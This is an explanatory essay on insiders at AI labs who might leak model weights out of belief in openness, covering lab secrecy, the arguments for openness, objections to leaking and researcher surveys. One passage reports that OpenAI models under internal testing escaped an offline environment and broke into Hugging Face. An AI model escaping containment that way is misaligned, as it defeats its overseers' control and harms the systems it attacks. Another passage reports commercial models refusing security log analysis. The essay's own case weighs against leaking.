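# Openness advocates inside AI labs and the risk of principled weight leaks

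## What a principled weight leak is, and why labs keep weights closed

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers that encode what it has learned. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell or give access to the models. Researchers disagree about which practice is right, and some who favour publishing weights work for companies that don't. A principled weight leak happens when such a person copies a model's weights and, without permission, releases them or hands them to someone else because they believe it is wrong to withhold them.

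### Weights, and who may download them

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation, which sets how information passes through many layers of number grids. The weights are the numbers in those grids, and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes two stages of training. Developers first train the model on a huge general collection of text, with a task such as guessing the next word or a missing one, and then on narrower material for jobs such as answering questions.

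Training a model takes far more computing than running it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a mid-sized model with about 117 billion weights, stored in a 60.8-gibibyte file that fits on a portable drive. The finished model runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but training it took 2.1 million hours of H100 time, or about 240 years on one chip.

The same imbalance holds at frontier labs, which train models at or near the most capable level of their day. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4. Rebuilding the model would also require the data and the know-how. Someone who already had the weights would need only the architecture and enough computing power to run them, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). RAND therefore called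 weights a lab's "crown jewels".

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models released with weights, training data and code, free of restrictions. Most public releases do not reach the last level. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The state of open source AI* (2026), and none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models and keep others closed, while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published none (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says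 It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

The capability gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated it at less than a year in February 2026, and by September Mozilla reported that it was about four months. As long as the gap stays that short, a leak of a leading closed model would make capabilities openly available some months early that open developers would probably have reached anyway. If the model had dangerous skills, those months could still matter a great deal.

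A leak cannot be undone. A developer who regrets a release can ask hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to take the files down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users. But anyone who has already saved a copy can keep running it, alter it, or post it elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas nobody can make people with downloaded copies install a fix. RAND concluded that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no value. Its discussion of irreversible leaks cites Meta's LLaMA, which leaked online in 2023.

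A planned release also gives the developer a chance to test how dangerous the weights could be in other hands. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), three independent groups of experts reviewed the method. The company released the model because even the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high risk. A leaked closed model may have no such result, and it loses the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers that provided part of its protection.

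### What counts as a principled leak

A principled weight leak occurs when an insider, acting out of conviction, releases a model's weights or hands them over without authority. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the weights, including employees, contractors, and the staff of partners or customers. A hacker who breaks in from outside and posts a model in the name of open science is therefore not a principled leaker, and neither is a researcher who persuades the company to publish.

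Several other events resemble a principled weight leak. In theft for money, the insider sells the weights or trades them for a job or a stake in a rival. In espionage, a government or company recruits, plants or pressures the insider and decides what they should take. In accidental exposure, someone misdirects a file or forgets to lock a storage folder, without deciding to release anything. A person who discloses documents about misconduct gives the public evidence of what the company did but does not release the weights.

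Departing staff also take algorithmic insights with them, meaning the techniques and know-how behind a model. RAND noted that an architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". The lab loses something valuable, but this isn't a weight leak because the new employer must still pay for the training.

A leaker's motives can be mixed. Someone angry about pay may also believe in open science, and a foreign official may flatter an engineer who already thinks their country has been unfairly shut out. The sensible test is whether the person would have leaked the weights without the money or pressure. Outsiders can seldom be confident of the answer, so some cases will remain open to dispute.

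A leaker can publish the weights for anyone to download, or hand them to a chosen recipient such as a government, a university or a group of researchers abroad. Someone might publish them out of a belief that science belongs to everyone, or that secrecy gives a few companies too much power. Someone with a narrower grievance, that one country or community is locked out, might choose a handover, as might someone who wants to give the leader a competitor. The lab will usually find out quickly if the weights are published, but it may never learn of a handover.

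Publishing weights also has the consequences of a handover, however, because it gives them to everyone, including the recipients the leaker would least like to help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his main worry is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than American ones and use them for military superiority or repression. He wrote this in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), during the summer 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models. A lab that shares his worry has reason to fear both publication and handover.

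### The labs' reasons for secrecy

Much of the safety case for closed weights is about control after release. Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts, while a downloaded model has no such filter and nobody can revoke access to it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency then gathering views on open weights, said that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If those groups had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

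Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this refusal is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can train it away. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can make open models ten times as resistant to hostile retraining as adding defences afterwards. But they also find that researchers still struggle to test whether such protection would survive a determined attacker.

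Labs also keep weights closed for commercial reasons. When OpenAI began selling access to its models in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing them. It said that sales would pay for its research, safety and policy work, that the models were so large that few outsiders could afford to run them, and that controlling access would let it respond to misuse (OpenAI (2020)). The argument about size is weaker now, since cloud companies rent out the necessary machines and developers have learned to compress models. Revenue has become a stronger reason, and labs also fear that rivals would get for free a model the lab had paid to train.

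OpenAI seems to have kept GPT-4 closed more for commercial reasons than for safety. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said the company withheld details of the model primarily because of competition, and that safety would become a weightier reason as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). A year later OpenAI told the NTIA that the loss of safeguards had "limited consequences" for the time being, because even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky, but it still kept GPT-4 closed.

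The safety argument has since gained ground. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was arguing that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, though Anthropic also competes with Z.ai. Amodei does not object to openness as such, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". An insider can agree with him and still conclude that their employer's model is safe enough to share and that the company is keeping it closed to protect its income. Because labs have both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, that conclusion can seem plausible even when it is wrong.

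### OpenAI's retreat from openness

OpenAI's history shows the mixture more clearly than any other lab's. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit, and its founding announcement promised to share any patents with the world and to strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code (OpenAI, 2015). The announcement made the openness norm (a research field's expectation that its members share methods, code, data or models) part of OpenAI's stated purpose.

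In private, the founders had a more limited idea of openness. Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder, that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, while it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company. In the fuller text quoted by VentureBeat, Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes". This remark matters more for leaks because, if the strategy worked, OpenAI hired people partly on a promise that its leaders did not expect to keep.

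OpenAI became less open gradually. In its Charter it still described itself as publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce that. In 2019 it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, because it feared uses such as phishing emails. It then released them in stages and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. The same year it created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in it, and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 only through its API.

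OpenAI went further with GPT-4 in March 2023, withholding the science as well as the weights. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company declined to disclose the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever said of the earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," in an interview quoted in Mollman's *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (2023). By then Musk was complaining that he had chosen the company's name because he meant it to be open source, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier "Yup".

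OpenAI later moved partly back toward openness. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over openness. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority (*Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, Fortune, 2025). That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a permissive licence. The larger of the two came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, on core reasoning tests. The company still kept its most valuable technology to itself (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), so staff who wanted openness had gained something, but not the weights of the leading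 models.

### Four links in a chain

A principled leak requires someone who is convinced that withholding the weights is wrong, has access to them, can copy them, and prefers leaking to the lawful alternatives. The chance that a given person leaks is the product of the chances of these four conditions, each estimated among people who meet the earlier ones. Estimating them this way matters because the researchers who care most about openness may never join a closed lab, or may leave it early, in which case the share of believers among people with access will be lower than in the field at large.

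A principled leaker has to believe that a particular model should be open. Many people can think that science should be open and still accept that their employer may keep one system closed. The leaker also has to be able to copy the weights, not just use the model. RAND observed that most work with weights does not require unrestricted read access to the whole file, so a lab can let staff run a model through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy.

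How hard model weights are to copy depends on the size of the file and how well it is protected. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, many times the size of gpt-oss, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should stop. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders.

Someone able to leak a model's weights would still have other ways to act on a belief in openness. They could argue for a release from within, as Altman's remarks suggest some at OpenAI were doing, or build open models elsewhere. Mollman reported that in the week of GPT-4's launch, Emad Mostaque, then head of the open-model company Stability AI, publicly offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to do that. A leaker would have to decide that an offer like this was not enough.

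## Why some researchers think withholding models is wrong

Some people oppose closed weights because they think science needs outside checking. Others fear that a few companies or one government will end up alone with the strongest systems, and still others object that American labs and officials are shutting other countries out. All three arguments came up in a public dispute over open-weight models in July 2026. A leaker's reason would affect whom they gave the weights to and what concession might change their mind.

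### The July 2026 letter

The dispute followed a hack in which OpenAI models under internal testing escaped from an offline test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, as Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). Many observers expected open-weight models to match those models' skill within months, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese open-weight models.

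Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, published an open letter on 24 July in which they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia (2026) posted it under the title *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

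Commercial interest explains much of where companies stand on open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from models that only they can run. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complained of self-interest among almost everyone involved, including academics like himself, who depend on open models for their research. An insider therefore has some reason to distrust both sides, including their own employer.

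OpenAI signed the letter, but it had also joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. An OpenAI spokesperson said open source was part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that the company did not specify. Critics of such warnings, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

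Amodei published Anthropic's position on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights and asked instead for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in early August that the administration's planned voluntary reviews would not cover cheaper open models.

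Neither camp argued that a closed lab has a duty to publish. The signatories defended developers who choose to release their own models, and OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed. The text that Microsoft (2026) posted with the longer list of names also calls for legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". An insider who thinks their lab is wrong to withhold its weights can use the signatories' reasons, but the signatories did not draw that conclusion.

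### Science needs outside checking

A scientific result deserves little trust until someone independent has checked it. The company that trains a closed model also reports how capable and safe the model is, and outsiders can check those claims only through the access the company allows. The July signatories warned that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out the scientific case in more detail in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the question. They point out that some research into how models work internally requires the weights, which an API does not expose. Open weights also let a second team repeat an experiment on the same model, and let poorly funded researchers build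 on systems they could not afford to train.

Access through a company can also fail when a researcher needs it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused on security grounds. Axios reported that the staff then used open models on their own machines. Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios he was very worried about losing access to Chinese open models.

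Some openness advocates go further and say that a model is common property. They argue that because it learned from text that millions of people wrote, using methods that university scientists had published, no company has the right to withhold it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright suit over pirated books gives this complaint some force, and Axios mentions the settlement as a reason the company is an awkward critic of copying.

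Critics reply that publishing weights helps science less than this suggests. Tse and colleagues concede that nobody can fully reproduce a model's training from the weights without the data and code. Outsiders can also check a model without everyone being given it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for thousands of hours in total before its release. An earlier paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, examines other ways to pursue the aims of open release. For example, a lab could let approved researchers study the weights on its own secured machines.

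Scientists have never published everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that biologists do not openly share protocols for making various bioweapons, since a published protocol stays available permanently.

Checking a model does not require releasing it publicly. The complaint that current checking is too narrow is harder to answer, because a company that invites testers can choose who they are and what they see.

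Someone who holds this view would be satisfied if the lab published its model, and often if another developer released a comparable open model instead. Researchers who study how models work need a strong model, but rarely one from a particular company. The exception is a researcher who doubts what a lab reports about its own model, because they need access to that model to check.

An insider acting for the sake of science would have to post the weights publicly, because a private handover would let only one group check them. The lab would soon notice, and it could prove the model was its own if it had trained in a distinctive response to a secret passphrase, a method Banerjee describes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*. Yet the leak would not help science much, because the weights would probably arrive without the training data or documentation, and many universities would hesitate to let their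 staff work with stolen files.

### Power should not rest with a few

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the argument about power in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. If AI becomes central to everything, he writes, open weights could make the difference between people living as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". People can own a model only if they hold its weights, because a company that offers a closed model sets the terms of use and can change them. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) similarly promised AI "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few", so an OpenAI insider who objects to closed weights can quote the company in support.

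The most serious version of this argument is about coercion. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI came to do most of the work in an economy, an army and a civil service, whoever controlled the best model might no longer need their cooperation. The remaining check would be rivals with a model about as good.

Someone with this fear also can't simply trust the state to restrain the companies. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Axios reported. In June the government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off foreign users of its newest models, without giving specific details of the security concern. Anthropic complied but objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair. If officials can dictate who uses a lab's models, they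 might one day keep the best one for themselves.

The main objection is that publishing weights also gives power to people who want to do harm. Amodei, for example, fears that a capable model could help attackers quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. The July signatories answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

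Each side may be right about a different danger. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but no country can develop a vaccine and give it to everyone that fast. So whether a release would help attackers or defenders more depends on what the model can do. We would learn more about that by testing each capable model before release, as Amodei proposes, than by relying on a general belief in openness or secrecy.

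Weights also confer less power than they seem to. Tse and colleagues observe that running and adapting the largest models takes a lot of computing and expertise, so a leak would most help organisations that were already strong. Astral Codex Ten adds that someone with open weights can use a frontier model but can't improve on it as a frontier lab can. The lab whose weights leaked would go on to train a better model. Artzi raises the question of who pays for training, since, if the accusations of distillation are true, open developers have relied partly on work that closed labs funded.

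A rival's release of a strong open-weight model would do much to reassure someone who worries about concentrated power. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that on 27 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which independent measures put within one generation of the American frontier. While such releases continue, worry about concentrated power gives an insider little reason to leak a model that will soon have an open equal. The motive would grow if one lab pulled far ahead, or stopped selling its best model and used it only internally.

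A leaker with this motive could publish the weights or give them to a single rival strong enough to balance the leader. The physicist Theodore Hall did the second when he passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because its diplomatic relations would suffer once the world knew of the theft. A state that received weights from a willing insider would have the same reason not to publish them.

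### Other countries should not be shut out

Claude Mythos Preview turned this general complaint into a practical one. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations because it feared that such a model could make large cyberattacks more likely (Nolan, 2026). The model had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* are all based in the United States and include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 further organisations that maintain critical software received access.

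Three weeks later, some American banks had the model but European banks did not. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, urged European authorities to ask Anthropic or the US government for access, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). He argued that European banks needed the model to protect themselves against attackers using this kind of AI. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June. British banks still lacked access in July, which a government AI adviser called a wake-up call, according to Euronext. The same report included a suggestion that the UK build relationships with AI companies in China and France.

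On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so through export controls, which limit what may go to foreigners. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have helped to build the models. The company responded by switching both models off for all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, RANE (2026) reported.

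The strongest form of the argument is that withholding a model leaves people exposed to risks without their consent. A bank in Frankfurt faces the same hackers as one in New York, but a foreign company and government decide whether it may use the best defence, and its customers have no vote in either. The problem is broader in poorer countries, where, Tse and colleagues argue, open weights let people study frontier models and adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect. China's leader, Xi Jinping, appealed to these concerns in July 2026 when he urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and promised to help developing ones, the Atlantic Council reported.

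Labs can reply that a limited release also protects foreigners, because defenders who get the model first can repair software used worldwide before attackers have anything similar. Wider access can follow, as it did with Mythos, and a rival may offer a similar model in the meantime. OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5, which Payment Expert (2026) described as a close replacement for Mythos.

Free weights may also fail to make a country independent. Sharma argues that Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the services around them, so the recipient comes to depend on those services. OpenAI has likewise described its open models as a way to get other countries building on "US-led rails". Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to confine its most sensitive models to domestic use.

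These replies make a good case for releasing a dangerous model in stages, but they don't explain why a German bank should wait longer than an American one. An insider from one of the excluded countries could reasonably still think the longer wait is unfair.

But the European banks were asking to use Mythos, not to own its weights. A lab could give them access through its API without releasing the weights, which makes this grievance the easiest of the three to settle. Countries could also cooperate on an alternative. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware for countries that want to depend on neither the United States nor China, though they would have to agree on standards and pool their purchasing power. American policy may limit what labs can offer. In an October Lawfare article on the new federal system for licensing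 models, Conner (2026) noted that the administration had not published its framework, and that outsiders could not tell whether it barred labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

If no concession came, a leaker with this motive would have little need to publish the weights. They would more likely approach a ministry, a national laboratory or a university at home, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did when he took Dutch centrifuge designs to Pakistan. The recipient could run the model privately, so there might be no outward sign of the loss. This kind of leak is also the hardest to distinguish from espionage.

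Hendrycks and colleagues say that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. A nationality rule could offend that many people, but the figure is not evidence that any of them would leak. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose removing these researchers, arguing that it would drive talent abroad and weaken the companies.

### From objecting to leaking

A person can accept all three arguments and still think it wrong to leak. The arguments are about a company's policy, and disagreeing with a policy doesn't by itself entitle an employee to break it. A doctor who thinks pharmacies should sell a drug without a prescription should not hand out the hospital's stock on that basis. To conclude that they may leak a model, an employee must also believe that leaking that particular model would do more good than harm, that no lawful course would be enough, and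 that they have the right to decide for everyone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues are unusual in discussing such insiders directly, writing that some people in AI organisations may want to release weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. They call belief in freedom of information "admirable in many contexts" but think that it often does not apply to national security. In their view, publicly releasing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much likelier than governments to make bioweapons. If they are right, an insider who posts such a model publicly could do more harm than a spy. This comparison applies only to models with those abilities, and leaking a weaker model might mainly reduce the lab's revenue.

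The simplest objection to leaking is that it breaks a promise. Labs give people access to weights on the understanding that they will keep the weights secure, and colleagues rely on that trust when they share their work. A leaker might answer that a promise to take part in something wrong isn't binding, or that the company broke its word first. Early recruits to OpenAI, for example, could point to the company's founding statements about openness.

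That is a real grievance, and it may justify a public protest or a resignation. It doesn't obviously justify taking the weights, because the people a leak might endanger didn't break any promise. Most people who joined recently also can't use this excuse, because they knew the company's models were closed.

A second objection is that a leak can do irreversible harm. Tse and colleagues describe release as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The leaker's best answer is that waiting can also do permanent harm. Hackers may ruin a company while it lacks a good defence, and a monopoly may become too strong to challenge. Leakers can add that open models will catch up within months anyway, so a leak would change little.

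If an equivalent open model is only months away, a leak brings the benefits forward by only those months, which undermines the leaker's own case. It also skips the checks that a planned release allows. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) want developers to share more capable models under the right conditions, but only with credible evidence that they can reduce the risks. A leaker would usually have no such evidence for the version they took.

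The leaker would also be acting alone on a question that divides experts. Philosophers call the danger here the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the person most optimistic about that step tends to decide for the group, and that person may be mistaken.

Suppose that 200 people at a lab could leak a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each has a one per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a leak is justified and acting on it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Colleagues influence one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the example shows how a reckless leak can happen even when the people in a group are careful. An insider who notices that many equally informed colleagues share their values and have not leaked has reason to doubt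 their own judgement.

A leaker could reply that the company is also acting alone, since a handful of unelected executives with a financial interest decide what the rest of the world may have. This is the leaker's strongest answer, and it supports giving outsiders more say over such decisions, but not letting a single employee, who is also unelected, make them. If critics, regulators or its own staff persuade the company that it was wrong to withhold a model, the company can still release it later, whereas a mistaken leak is permanent. A leaker who objects that too few people control AI is also being inconsistent by deciding for everyone alone.

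A leak could easily damage the cause it was meant to help. Labs would probably respond by giving fewer people, including outside researchers, access to the weights. If criminals used the leaked model in a serious attack, governments might restrict open models in general. Astral Codex Ten predicts that even a small disaster involving open weights would bring a ban, and argues that defenders of open weights therefore need to avoid such a disaster.

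Leaking weights could still be justified in some circumstances. The hardest case for opponents of leaking would be an insider who had good evidence that a company or government was about to use a model to seize power, and who could not get help from a court, regulator or journalist in time. Even then, leaking documents would usually expose the plan better than leaking the weights. Leaking the weights would make sense only if a rival needed an equal model to resist and had the computing power to run it. A lab keeping a profitable product closed would not by itself meet these conditions.

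Most people who dislike their industry's direction object openly. In the week of the letter and Amodei's reply, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public petition for tools to slow AI development. Artzi wrote his defence of open models while employed by Google DeepMind. He disclosed the job, said he was writing only as a Cornell professor, and left Google out of the discussion.

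## How widely AI researchers hold these views

In surveys, most AI researchers favour openness in general terms, but far fewer say that developers must always share a trained model. The largest survey reached mainly university researchers, who have no frontier model to leak, so the results represent the field that labs recruit from fairly well but the labs' own staff much less well.

### Conference authors in 2019

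The political scientist Baobao Zhang and her colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and published the results in 2021. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 524 (about 17 per cent) responded. OpenAI only began selling access to its models in 2020, so few respondents can have had anything like today's closed models in mind.

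Zhang's team asked which parts of a research project its authors should share. Eighty-four per cent of respondents said that authors must always share a high-level description of the methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. A likely reason is that a competitor can use a trained model immediately, while a short description reveals little that cost money to produce.

The word "always" probably lowered the second figure. The 22 per cent would not include someone who thinks developers should usually publish weights but hold back dangerous models, so more people than that must have liked the idea of open models.

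Many respondents also accepted limits on openness. Fifty-nine per cent supported pre-publication review, in which an institution checks research for possible harms before releasing it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43 per cent must have supported both this review and the rule about always describing methods, because the two figures, 59 and 84 per cent, add up to 143.

Zhang's team also scored support for sharing trained models on a scale from 0 to 5. Academics averaged 3.54 and industry researchers 3.05. People with a first degree from Asia averaged 4.04, compared with 3.16 for those with one from North America. All four averages are above the scale's midpoint of 2.5, including that of industry researchers, whose employers had the most to lose.

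Zhang's team found a gap of 0.49 points between academic and industry researchers, but it was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could have produced it. For example, if 50 people from each group had answered, and individual answers typically lay about 1.5 points from their group's average, chance differences in who replied could have created a gap of 0.6 points.

The gap by place of first degree is wider, at 0.88 points, but the groups are too small to connect it with the complaint that American labs shut other countries out. Anyone who compares many subgroups will also find a few wide gaps by chance, and "Asia" includes allies of the United States as well as its main rival. Someone who studied in Delhi or Seoul may have learned by using models that other people had published. A lab that treated such people as suspects would be relying on an average difference of opinion about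 good scientific practice.

A bigger survey of the same kind could not predict a leak either. People can want their whole field to share models without being willing to take one from their employer. Anyone who did intend to leak a model would also have good reason to lie, and leakers would be so rare that a survey could miss them altogether. If Zhang's team had asked all 524 people whether they would leak a model, and all had truthfully said no, the real share in the field could still have been as high as 0.6 per cent (the usual upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, roughly three divided by the number of people asked). At a lab where 200 people could copy the weights, that is about one person.

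Zhang's team asked researchers how they would react if their employer took up work on autonomous weapons. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in public. Some of them would surely not have followed through, since it is easier to say such things in a questionnaire than to do them. But the answers suggest that a sizeable minority of researchers think of their work in moral terms and expect to act on that. Resigning and speaking out are both open ways to object, and neither involves taking anything from the employer. Most people would probably also think it worse to build autonomous weapons than to keep a model closed, so the same question about openness would likely have drawn fewer threats to resign.

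### Four thousand researchers in 2024

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey. The team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers whose papers on AI had appeared online between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024, 7,595 of them started the questionnaire. The analysis used 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the people invited. The team acknowledges that people who answer such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field.

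Respondents worked in 92 countries, and a quarter of respondents were in the United States and 8 per cent in China. Universities and research organisations employed 77 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent, fewer than a thousand people, worked in government or in industry, which here includes any kind of company whose employees write papers on AI.

Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source", so support for openness extends well beyond a few campaigners. A majority also thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting AI research priorities, a view close to the argument about concentrated power.

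It is unclear what these researchers were agreeing to, because O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open source" undefined, as people in the field dispute its meaning. Stoltz and colleagues explain that even Meta's downloadable models do not meet the formal definition, because Meta restricts how people may use them. One respondent may have wanted developers to publish weights, another may have wanted the training data and code as well, and a third may simply have liked the phrase. The statement also did not address whether it is wrong for a company to keep its model closed.

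Another question in the survey, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", gives a better idea of how strongly people feel. The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, putting some in more than one. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent. Concentration of power reached 3.9 per cent, the pursuit of profit 3.2 per cent and the conduct of big technology companies 2.1 per cent. Under 1 per cent raised the state of AI research itself, including one person who wrote that its "leading edge" was no longer in universities, and 0.6 per cent mentioned secrecy about how developers build their models. The last five worries add up to about as much as malicious use alone, with no allowance for overlap.

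Few respondents put closed models, or the power they confer, near the top of their list of worries. Someone ready to give up a career for open models probably would, although people can care a lot about something without naming it as their greatest worry. The most common worry, that people will use AI to do harm, is if anything a reason to keep dangerous weights private.

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for what those systems do. A sense of responsibility might make an insider more willing to defy an employer they thought was doing wrong, but it should also make them think about what strangers would do with a leaked model.

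O'Donovan and colleagues do not break down the open-source answers by employer, but they do for a related question, whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their text or images. Of the academics, 47 per cent said yes, compared with 43 per cent of those in industry, which is not a significant difference. Together with Zhang's result, this suggests that people who move to a company keep many of the opinions common in universities. The evidence is weaker for staff at a frontier lab, whose pay and shares depend on a closed model.

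The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, stressed that researchers "do not speak with one voice". Opinion also seems to divide more evenly when a question mentions the danger. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a YouCongress poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open-source models that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction. The poll is weak evidence of how opinion divides across the whole field, and the two surveys reached different people. But many who agree that advanced models should be open would plausibly make an exception for a model that could help to start an epidemic. Whether they leaked such a model would depend on whether they believed their lab's account of the danger.

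### What lab staff have said

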